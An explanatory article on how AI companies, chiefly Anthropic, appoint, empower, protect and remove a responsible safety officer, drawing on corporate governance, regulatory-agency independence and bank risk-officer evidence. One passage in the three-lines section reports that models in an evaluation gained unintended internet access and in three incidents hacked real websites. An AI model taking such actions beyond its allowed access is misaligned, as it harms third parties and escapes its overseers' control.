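# How a safety officer at an AI company is appointed, protected and removed

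## What a responsible safety officer at an AI company does

A responsible safety officer, or safety officer for short, is the one person at an artificial intelligence (AI) company who is accountable for whether the company follows its own safety rules. The title varies between companies. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, it is Responsible Scaling Officer, after the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

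A safety officer's job can include refusing something the rest of the company wants. How freely an officer can refuse depends a good deal on who appoints them, who can dismiss them and how long they serve.

A typical decision is whether to release a newly trained model when its evaluations (the tests a developer runs to find out what a model can do) show that a persistent person with an undergraduate science degree could get substantial help from it in making a chemical weapon. Engineers have built filters to block such requests, but testers have got past them a few times. The sales team has customers waiting, and a rival will probably release something comparable within weeks.

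A company that delays a model can lose ground to its competitors. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how far a model's behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei called the delay substantial in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported the same day that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors did not visibly punish the decision, though one day's trading is weak evidence.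 A safety officer matters more when the chief executive, unlike Amodei in this case, wants to go ahead despite bad evaluation results.

### The board, the chief executive and the bylaws

The chief executive runs a company from day to day. The board of directors oversees the company and can dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had fired him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Shareholders normally elect directors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of them, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

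The Responsible Scaling Officer's powers rest on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so amending the policy can change them. The policy is easier to change than bylaws, which are a company's standing rules on matters such as how the board votes and what powers its officers hold. Changing a bylaw takes a formal vote of the directors or the shareholders. The chief executive and the officer propose amendments to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic put five versions of the policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

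### The six duties of the Responsible Scaling Officer

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the Responsible Scaling Officer is the member of staff responsible for putting the policy into practice. The officer has six listed duties, and Anthropic leaves room for others:

1. to propose updates to the policy when it needs them;
2. to approve decisions about developing or deploying models, on the strength of the company's risk assessments;
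3. to check that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, fit the policy;
4. to oversee how the company implements the policy, including whether enough resources go to it;
5. to receive reports that someone may have broken the policy, and to deal with them;
6. to make the judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

Much of the officer's work is routine supervision. In October 2024, a review of the first year of Anthropic's policy found that one round of evaluations had finished three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic judged the added risk minimal.

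The fifth duty comes with a check on the officer. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also gets a quarterly update on all such reports, whether or not an investigation confirmed them.

A safety officer's interpretation of the policy may matter as much as the better-known duty of approving models. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. A company can cross it when AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a filing to investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes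 the filing and compares it with a document dated one day earlier, in which Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

The difference matters, though, because Anthropic must obtain an outside review when it publishes a heavily redacted risk assessment of a "highly capable" model, and a model counts as highly capable if it crosses this same threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but no single model has, it is unclear whether Anthropic must get a review. The sixth duty leaves that question to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

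The same officer proposes changes to the thresholds. Version 3.4 revised the threshold for automated research four months before Anthropic declared it met. Anthropic said the threshold had proven hard to put into measurable terms, which is believable. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that any leading AI company whose model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless will move the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. An officer who feels commercial pressure could give way either when drafting a threshold or when applying it.

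### How a Risk Report gains approval

Anthropic describes the approval procedure in most detail for its Risk Reports, which are public documents due every three to six months. In them, the company describes the dangers its models pose and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify them. The reports cover every publicly available model and some that only Anthropic's staff use.

Anthropic's subject experts do the assessments and write the draft. Colleagues then check it for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review by Claude of the chapter on misaligned models. According to the blogger thezvi, the review includes one of thezvi's own worries, that a company that knows what it will measure will end up managing the measurement.

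The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Together they decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about developing or deploying the models. After approving the report, they promptly send it, their decision and the internal comments to the board and the Trust. At least 200 employees also receive the full text.

So the board and the Trust ordinarily learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. But both must explicitly approve the Risk Report when what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger.

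The exception has a weakness because Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the argument played a major part. Presumably the officer has to interpret this too. Two executives who would rather not put a decision to the board have some reason to justify it on other grounds. Williams and Freund suggest a simpler rule that would require board approval for any model above a certain level of capability, and they think it would be a relatively small burden on the company. It would also be harder to avoid by careful drafting.

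The policy also has no rule for when the chief executive and the officer disagree. Since the determination belongs to both, the natural reading is that either one can block approval by refusing. But no provision refers a deadlock to the board. In practice, whichever of the two can outlast or replace the other would probably prevail.

The officer does have one power to act alone. A Risk Report counts as significantly redacted if the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges that an outside researcher could not properly assess the risk from the public version. The plain wording requires only one of the four to make that judgment, so for a highly capable model the officer could force an external review over the chief executive's objection. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report, though thezvi notes that it had not done so for the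 August report.

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, so it makes many decisions between reports. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. For an internal model, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The August report covered one such model, which Anthropic calls Model 2 and uses only internally. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic has a review process before internal deployment, but staff may already be using a model by the time a Risk Report assesses it more broadly.

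### Advice, sign-off and orders to stop work

A safety officer may hold any of three powers, and they differ in what happens if nobody does anything further.

An officer with advisory power gives an opinion, and someone else decides. In the chemical weapons example, the officer writes a memo against the release, and the release goes ahead unless the memo persuades the chief executive. Advice can be useful, especially if the board sees it too, but a decision-maker who overrules it risks no more than some embarrassment.

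When a safety officer has sign-off authority, the default is that a model stays unreleased until the officer approves it. The officer can block a release by withholding a signature, and the chief executive then has to persuade the officer, change the rules or replace the officer.

An order to stop work applies to something already under way, such as a training run or a model that customers are using. It is harder to give because the officer must act first, often on incomplete evidence, and the costs of stopping begin at once.

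Anthropic's officer has sign-off authority over "relevant" development and deployment decisions, and shares that authority with the chief executive for Risk Reports. The officer's six duties do not include a personal power to halt a training run or withdraw a released model. The company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and it added a sentence saying so in April 2026. The officer's lack of a power to halt may matter more as companies keep their strongest models in-house, because an officer whose approval is needed only at release would get involved late.

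A safety officer also needs grounds for refusing sign-off. Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and an officer could cite that sentence. Anthropic removed it in version 3.0 of the policy, arguing that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful rivals. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, though they doubt the company would have paused even under the earlier wording. Earlier versions also had an escape clause for cases where competitors did not match Anthropic's precautions.

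Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It also promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind and it cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. In other cases, the officer and the chief executive weigh risks against benefits. A refusal now depends more on the officer's own judgement than it did under the old text, and a chief executive can more easily treat it as one opinion among several.

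### The three lines

Banks and many other large companies divide the people who deal with risk into three lines. The first line is the teams that build and sell the product, who are responsible for managing the risks they create. The second line checks and challenges those teams' decisions but is not responsible for the product or the research. The third line, internal audit, assesses whether the first two are managing risk properly. It normally reports to the board so that executives cannot suppress its findings.

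In an AI company, the researchers who train a model and the managers who sell it belong to the first line. A company can try to rely on that line alone. Elon Musk has said his company xAI has no safety department because everyone is responsible for safety, according to thezvi. In thezvi's view, a company needs a safety department and should also treat its other researchers as responsible.

A safety officer belongs mainly to the second line. Sign-off authority complicates this, because an officer who decides jointly with the chief executive that a model's benefits outweigh its risks shares responsibility for that decision. An officer who approved a model that later causes harm may be slow to see the mistake. This is a reason to limit the second line to advice, but a company can ignore advice exactly when it matters most. Sign-off authority still seems justified for the most dangerous models,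 provided that somebody else reviews the officer's decisions afterwards.

Anthropic commits to regular internal reviews of how it implements the policy but does not name a unit to do them. Retrospective reviews can find problems that supervision missed at the time. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. thezvi writes that the company noticed only during a large retrospective review, which it began after events at OpenAI.

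The officer's post is modeled on the chief risk officer in banking, who heads the second line of defense. In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022), the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposed ways for AI companies to adopt the scheme. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts on what the companies building the most advanced systems should do, including whether they should have a chief risk officer. That September, Anthropic committed to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.0 expanded the officer's duties in October 2024.

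### Posts that resemble the safety officer's

A chief compliance officer makes sure a company obeys the law. This job overlaps with the responsible safety officer's, but a release can be lawful and still fail the company's own policy. Anthropic handles its legal duties, including those under California's AI safety statute SB 53, in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* describes as voluntary.

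A head of safety research runs the teams that study how models go wrong and develop ways to prevent it. Those teams supply much of the evidence the safety officer uses to make decisions. Anthropic's list of duties doesn't forbid one person from holding both posts, but that person would then be judging whether their own team's work was good enough.

Directors on a board committee oversee executives and meet from time to time. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees model releases and can delay them, a power similar to sign-off authority. But directors see what management brings them, while an officer on the staff can follow a model through months of training and testing.

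Outside auditors and reviewers examine a company's work but do not approve its decisions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review relied on that report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, and made no redactions. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not on whether its decisions were good.

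*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. They may come to know nearly as much about a model as the safety officer does, but under the current policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still hold approval authority.

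## How AI companies appoint and replace safety leaders today

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the Responsible Scaling Officer as "a designated member of staff" but does not specify who designates the officer, how long the officer serves or what would justify removing them. Anthropic promises to maintain the position, which has remained in the policy through every revision since 2023, including the rewrite of February 2026.

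The post therefore has more protection than the person who holds it, because Anthropic would have to amend the policy to abolish the post but not to replace the officer. An officer could refuse to join the chief executive in proposing a change that weakened the role, but a chief executive with the power to appoint a successor could choose one who would agree to propose it.

Where a company has no special rule, ordinary corporate practice presumably applies. Anthropic described that practice in 2023, when it introduced the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A board selects and oversees the leadership team, especially the chief executive, and those leaders hire and manage everyone else. This suggests that the chief executive chooses the Responsible Scaling Officer and can dismiss them without giving a reason, unless the officer's contract provides more protection. The board could intervene under its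 general authority over management, and it may well expect a say over such a senior post, but no rule would require it to approve the choice or hear the officer before a dismissal.

### Anthropic's officers so far

Anthropic has publicly named two holders of the post, both of them co-founders with another senior job. Sam McCandlish held it while chief technology officer. In October 2024, Anthropic announced, together with version 2.0 of the policy, that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would succeed McCandlish. The post dates from September 2023, so McCandlish served for at most about thirteen months. The current policy does not require Anthropic to tell the public when the officer changes.

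Giving the post to a chief science officer has some advantages, because that person understands the models, hears about them early and has the standing to argue with the chief executive. The drawback is that they also help to decide what the company builds. A December 2025 comparison of AI companies' safety frameworks gave Anthropic 75% on having an executive risk officer, but raised doubts about whether the post belonged to the second line. Those doubts seem fair, because an officer with both jobs may have to refuse approval for a model that their own colleagues spent months developing.

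McCandlish and Kaplan are also founders, and both are among the seven members of the company through which the founders vote, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). A chief executive would probably find it much harder to dismiss one of them than to dismiss a manager hired from outside. This gives a founder some ability in practice to decide against the wishes of people with power over them, even though the written rules provide very little independence.

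It does not make them independent of Anthropic's commercial success. Before the company went public, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder owned about 240 million ordinary shares. Lichtenberg's other figures imply that this is around 1.4% of the company. *AISN #86*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that the share offering on 19 November valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so each founder's holding was worth roughly $21 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but each founder's remaining 20% would still be worth about $4 billion.

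A founder may care more about the company's mission than about money, and the pledges are some evidence of that. But the founders Anthropic has chosen have more to lose financially from a delayed model than an outsider with no shares would. The company could avoid this drawback by hiring such an outsider, who would be easier to dismiss and would need written protection that a founder can largely do without.

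### Who controls Anthropic's board

The officer's security depends partly on who chooses the board. A single special share lets the Trust elect and remove most of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. Another special share gives the founders 50.1% of the general vote, which counts towards electing the remaining directors. Neither share carries any right to profits.

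The founders' 50.1% of the general vote does not apply to the seats that the Trust fills, so these powers cannot simply be added together. Public investors in Anthropic divide the other 49.9% and will generally be unable to change the result of any shareholder vote.

However, if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares. A serious disagreement among the founders over safety could therefore let investors decide shareholder resolutions, and many investors presumably care mainly about returns. The Trust would still control most board seats. The founders' share also lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain in their voting company for 90 days.

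The Trust has no direct power over the officer's job. Anthropic states in its share prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI. They act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. In April 2026, for example, the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board.

If the chief executive dismissed an officer for refusing to approve a model, trustees who objected would have to persuade the directors to reverse the decision, or replace enough directors to form a board that would. This might work, and the possibility could discourage a chief executive from dismissing the officer. But it is a slow and drastic response to a single dismissal, and the company might release the model before the trustees had finished.

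Trustees would also have to judge whether the officer had been right. In late October 2026, the Trust had four members and an empty seat, by Lichtenberg's account:

- Neil Buddy Shah, its chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June;
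- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security and joined in October.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) says the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The original five trustees in 2023 included Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI systems follow human intentions. Of those five, only Shah remains. The current trustees have plenty of experience with powerful institutions, but they would probably have to rely on other people's advice in a technical dispute between the chief executive and the safety officer. The officer would ordinarily be one of the first people they asked.

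The trustees' terms have been public since Anthropic set up the Trust. Each trustee initially served for one year, and the trustees elected their own successors. Shah was chair in 2023 and still chair in 2026, so if terms have stayed at one year, the other trustees have re-elected Shah several times. Trustees depend on their colleagues for reappointment, not on the chief executive. Anthropic's published policy includes no similar terms for the officer.

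Anthropic also included what it called failsafe provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the Trust gained control of more board seats. Anthropic justified the provisions by calling the Trust an experiment that it might not get right the first time. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders have their own class of stock, which votes only on limited matters.

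The Trust gives a safety officer some support, but only from a distance. The founders can prevent ordinary investors from taking over the company, which should help an officer whose decisions reduce short-term profit. But their votes can't remove the company's financial obligations. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand, and reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its own development. An officer who holds back a major model may therefore hold back revenue that the company expects to need.

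### Complaints about the officer, and by the officer

Anthropic does not specify in its policy which board member must receive a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on the board, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs it. As the policy is worded, sending the complaint to either of them would meet the requirement.

Sending complaints about the officer to a board member is adequate when the officer is accused of carelessness or of treating colleagues badly. It is less suitable when the officer is accused of giving in to the chief executive, because the chief executive could be the board member who receives the complaint. Anthropic could easily fix this by sending such complaints to a director the Trust elected.

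Anthropic promises to protect staff, including the officer, from retaliation if they report possible breaches of the policy. An officer who lost the job after reporting that the chief executive was ignoring the policy could at least argue that the company had broken this promise. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its internal reporting channels and gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. It published the revised rules in March.

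The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, in ways that would discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. This may be the most useful protection a departing officer has. The chief executive can end the officer's authority over models, but has to consider that the officer may then explain publicly why they left. Confidentiality duties would still limit what a former officer could reveal, and the officer would no longer be the one making decisions.

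### OpenAI's changes in 2026

At OpenAI, the directors on the Safety and Security Committee share the power to delay a model's release. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, whose decisions it would examine. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, has reportedly joined since. He worked on alignment at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, and would give the committee an alignment specialist, which Anthropic's Trust now seems to lack.

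The committee's power over releases does not by itself give it a say in who leads OpenAI's safety staff. In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, who had led the company's work on safety systems, left. OpenAI placed safety under a vice-president responsible for both research and safety. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which worked on catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied the report. In October, the company dismissed three employees who worked on safety.

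These events do not prove that OpenAI pushed anyone aside for being too cautious, because people quit or are dismissed for many reasons. A single head of research and safety could even help the safety staff by bringing them into projects earlier and giving them a senior advocate.

Still, the July change put the same executive over the people who develop models and the people who question whether those models are safe. If the two groups disagree, the vice-president can settle the dispute before it reaches the chief executive or the committee. The directors may then see a recommendation that everyone supports, with little sign that anyone objected.

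A company can effectively remove a safety leader without dismissing them, by abolishing the post, splitting it or moving it under another executive. A contract that only restricts dismissal would not prevent that. Outsiders can also find it hard to tell when this has happened, as the argument over the preparedness team shows. A company may regard a team as merged or renamed, while former members regard the same change as the end of the team.

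Management cannot abolish OpenAI's committee in a reorganisation as easily as it could a lone officer's post, because the committee is made up of directors and the board controls its own committees. But the directors need staff who will bring them bad news. A committee that oversees releases would be in a stronger position if it also had to approve the appointment and removal of whoever leads that staff.

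### What lawmakers have asked for

Companies invented these arrangements before legislators took an interest in them. Williams and Freund explain that the companies' voluntary safety frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and describe the internal governance that ensures they carry it out. This leaves each company considerable freedom to design its own safety post. The law limits removal more directly, by forbidding retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain serious dangers or violations. A safety officer would normally be such an employee. However, the protection covers reporting, and refusing to sign a document may not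 count as making a report, so a cautious officer would put their objections in writing.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to defining who is responsible for managing serious risks at each level of the organisation. One recognised way to do this is to have a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, support and monitor the company's handling of those risks. That executive must not also be responsible for core activities such as research and product development.

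This condition on appointment is demanding by the standards of current practice. Neither a chief science officer who runs research nor a vice-president in charge of both research and safety would meet it. A company with such an officer could comply by giving the monitoring role to a different executive, or by arguing that another division of responsibilities suits it better. The first option would leave it with two senior people responsible for safety, and it would matter a good deal which of them could stop a release.

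In the United States, proposals for federal legislation have focused on other safeguards. In November 2026, Amodei outlined five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the whole field. A company safety officer was not among them. Anthropic had already shared a draft bill with a few congressional offices, and the draft leaked in October. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to critics that the draft left out some of what the company eventually wanted in law, partly because its ideas on pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and argues that it missed the bill's central problem.

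One reason to start with outside evaluators is that their careers don't have to depend on the chief executive of the company they examine. But they can only report their findings unless a law gives someone the power to act on them.

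## What independence means for a safety officer

A safety officer is independent to the extent that they can decide against the interests of the people with power over them and bear the personal consequences. Those people usually include the chief executive and the directors. The officer may lose their job, end up with less wealth, stall their career or lose some friends at work.

Most decisions don't test a safety officer's independence. When the evaluations look reassuring and everyone wants to release a model, a fully independent officer will approve it, just as one who depends entirely on the chief executive would. A serious disagreement may come only once in several years, so outsiders can't learn much from an officer never having refused anything.

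Whether an officer can bear the consequences of refusing depends partly on their circumstances. An officer with savings and three job offers can risk a dismissal that would ruin a colleague with a mortgage and a work visa. Rules can make refusing less risky, but a company can also choose someone for whom the risk is already low.

*Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) defines a regulatory agency's political independence as the degree to which it makes daily decisions without threats or inducements from politicians, and without considering what politicians would prefer. The last condition applies to safety officers too. An officer who drops an objection because they expect the chief executive to react badly has not acted independently, even if nobody threatened them or offered them anything. Nobody else will probably ever know that the officer had an objection.

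### Authority, competence, impartiality and accountability

Authority is the power to make binding decisions. An officer can have sign-off authority but very little independence if the chief executive would replace them the first time they used it. A university professor who criticises the company in public is completely independent of it but has no authority over it. Hanretty and Koop likewise treat the scope of an agency's powers as separate from its independence.

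Competence is the ability to judge the evidence. Protecting an officer does not make them more competent, and it makes an incompetent officer harder to replace. A board that plans to give an officer strong protection therefore has more reason to take its time over the appointment.

An independent officer may still be biased. Suppose an officer believes that the world will be safer if their company stays ahead of its rivals, and approves nearly everything for that reason. Nobody has pressured them, and job security would not change their mind. A second reviewer with different views might catch some of the resulting mistakes.

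An independent officer still has to explain their decisions. They can publish reasons, answer questions from directors and submit to a review afterwards, and they can still lose the post for misconduct. Hanretty and Koop score an agency that sends the government an annual report for information as more independent than one whose report needs the government's approval. Similarly, a board could read the officer's reasons for every refusal without having the power to reverse it.

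### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is what the rules provide, and actual independence is what an officer can do in practice. Hanretty and Koop tested whether more formal independence goes with more actual independence at 87 regulatory agencies in Western Europe. They scored each agency's legal protections, then used the careers of 321 agency heads to estimate its actual independence. An agency scored lower on actual independence if its heads changed often, or if a new head tended to arrive within six months of a new government.

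Agencies with stronger legal protection were more independent in practice. Agencies were also more independent in countries with a stronger rule of law, and in countries where more political actors had to agree before anyone could act against an agency.

Turnover is an imperfect measure, because an obedient agency head may also last a long time. Hanretty and Koop looked at the 26 heads who had served for twelve years or more and found little sign that they had been subservient. They also found few clear dismissals, as agency heads tended to resign first. In most of the political departures they describe, a government declined to reappoint the agency head.

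The result about multiple actors probably applies to companies too, although a chief executive usually has tighter control over staff than a minister has over a regulator. If the chief executive alone can dismiss a safety officer, one person's irritation is enough to remove the officer. If the directors must also agree, somebody has to persuade them, and the officer has time to argue against dismissal. The counterpart of the rule of law would be a company's habit of following its own policies when they become inconvenient.

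### How pressure reaches an officer

Pressure can reach a safety officer by at least eight routes, and each needs a different rule to block it.

| Route | How it works | A rule that could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | The chief executive removes an officer who refuses approval | Removal for cause only, with the directors' consent |
| Non-renewal | The officer needs the goodwill of whoever decides on a second term | A non-renewable term |
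| Removal by reorganisation | The company abolishes, splits or moves the post | The same consent for changing the post as for dismissing its holder |
| Pay and shares | A refusal reduces the officer's bonus or wealth | Fixed cash pay, which the directors set |
| Budget and staff | Managers cut the officer's budget or reassign the analysts | A budget from the board, and the officer's consent to transfers |
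| Access to information | Results reach the officer late, incomplete or not at all | A right to see every evaluation and question any employee |
| Loyalty to colleagues | A refusal hurts people the officer likes and works with | A ban on holding another post in the company |
| The next job | The officer hopes for a promotion, or for work at a firm that wants the model released | A paid waiting period before taking such a job |

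A chief executive who cannot dismiss a safety officer can still put pressure on them in other ways, and protection against dismissal doesn't imply protection against those. Among the agencies Hanretty and Koop scored, rules about budgets and personnel were only weakly related to the other legal protections. An agency whose head had a secure term was not much more likely than any other to control its own hiring. An AI company could easily protect its safety officer from dismissal but not protect their control over staffing, since a clause about dismissal is simple to write, while a clause about staffing means giving up some control over money.

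Controlling what information officers receive, and when, may be the easiest way for a company to weaken their independence. If it sends an officer 300 pages of results on Friday for a launch on Monday, it can prevent a proper review without threatening anyone. An officer with sign-off authority can refuse to sign until they have had time to read the results, but this does not help if they have never heard of a worrying evaluation. They also need a complete list of the evaluations the company has run, including abandoned ones, and a way to get the results without asking the head of research.

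Loyalty is the hardest to deal with by rule, because no policy can forbid feelings. An officer may have hired some of the people whose model they are about to block, and may know how hard they worked on it. If the company regards itself as more careful than its rivals, the officer may also feel that blocking the model helps a less careful one. A ban on holding a second post at least keeps the officer from judging their own team's work, and it is a familiar rule for regulators. In Hanretty and Koop's index, the question of whether an agency's head may hold other public offices separated more protected agencies from less protected ones better than any other question.

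Worry about the next job can make a safety officer less independent, because few companies build the most advanced models and an officer known for stopping releases may find that none of the others wants to hire them. A waiting period before the next job stops an officer from being rewarded with a particular position, but it doesn't address this wider worry, and it makes the post less attractive unless the company pays for the time. An officer who knows when the post will end has more reason to think about the next job.

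### Pay and shares

A safety officer who owns company stock can lose money by refusing to approve a model. To use invented figures, if the officer holds $20 million in stock and everyone expects a refusal to lower the share price by 5%, refusing would cost the officer $1 million. If the same officer owned no shares and earned a fixed cash salary of $1 million a year, the fall in price would cost them nothing, as long as they kept the job.

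Shares also give an officer some reason to be careful, because a disaster would lower the price too, but that reason can be too weak to stop them from approving a dangerous model. Suppose a model might cause a disaster that makes the company's stock worthless. An officer who cared only about their own wealth would compare a certain loss of $1 million from not approving the model with the chance of losing $20 million in a disaster. The two are equal when the chance of disaster is 5%, so at 4% the officer does better by approving the model. Few people outside the company would accept such a risk, and the calculation ignores the harm to everyone else.

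The balance stays at 5% no matter how many shares the officer owns, because a smaller holding reduces both losses by the same proportion. An officer who sold half the stock would still be tempted the same way, but less strongly.

Unvested stock, which an employee forfeits on leaving, may be a bigger problem than the fall in price. If half of the $20 million has not vested and the company dismisses the officer for refusing, the officer loses that $10 million and 5% of the other $10 million, or $10.5 million. Even a one-in-ten chance of dismissal would raise the expected cost of refusing from $1 million to $1.95 million. A company could remove most of this added cost by agreeing to let the officer's stock vest in full if it dismisses them without cause.

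The 5% fall is only an assumption. The price could rise, and an officer usually can't know in advance how investors will react. But an officer with a large holding has a reason to care about the reaction that an officer on a fixed salary mostly lacks.

Paying the officer in fixed cash would also lead some good candidates to turn the job down, because an officer without shares at a fast-growing AI company would watch colleagues become rich. To attract them, the directors could offer a much higher salary. They could also hold back part of it for several years and cancel that part if a serious safety failure came to light. This would tie the officer's pay to safety, as long as nobody could count a slow release as a failure.

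Bank regulators dealt with a version of this problem after the financial crisis. In September 2009, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities across countries, issued standards on pay. The FSB (2009) says large financial institutions should decide the pay of risk and compliance staff independently of other business areas, so the head of a trading desk should have no say in the bonus of the person who limits the desk's trades. Institutions should also pay these staff enough to attract qualified and experienced people, and judge them mainly on the objectives of their own function.

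That falls short of fixed cash. For senior executives and others whose actions materially affect risk, the same standards favour substantial variable pay, with more than half in shares or something similar and much of it deferred for at least three years. A chief risk officer who is also a senior executive could come under both sets of provisions. The FSB also wants employees to promise not to take out financial protection against a fall in the value of their pay. This makes sense for a trader, who should lose money if the trades go wrong, but it preserves the financial penalty for an officer whose job includes refusing profitable business.

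The part of the EU's capital requirements directive on *Prudential Supervision* similarly requires the pay of control staff to depend on their own objectives, not on how well the business areas they control perform. Under the directive, a board committee directly oversees the pay of the most senior risk and compliance officers.

An AI company could copy that arrangement, but the principle has stronger implications there than in a bank. A bank has many lines of business, so a risk officer can own its shares without depending heavily on any one trading desk. A company that sells access to a few models gets nearly all its value from them, and its safety officer oversees those models. Paying the officer in shares therefore ties their pay to the performance of the business they oversee.

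### Evidence from bank risk officers

Banks offer the best statistical evidence on posts like the safety officer's, because many have chief risk officers and publish their losses. Two studies of the 2007–08 crisis found that banks with more powerful or more independent risk officers did better.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the assets of the American banking system in 2007. They built an index from six facts about each bank:

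- whether it had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether they were among its five best-paid executives;
- how their pay, leaving out shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay;
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with experience in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

The main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7% across the whole sample. Between 1995 and 2010, an increase of one standard deviation in the index (a typical difference between banks) went with tail risk that was 5.4% to 13.2% lower the following year. The larger figure comes from comparing each bank with itself over time. For a bank with average tail risk, the loss would fall from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%, a useful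 but modest reduction.

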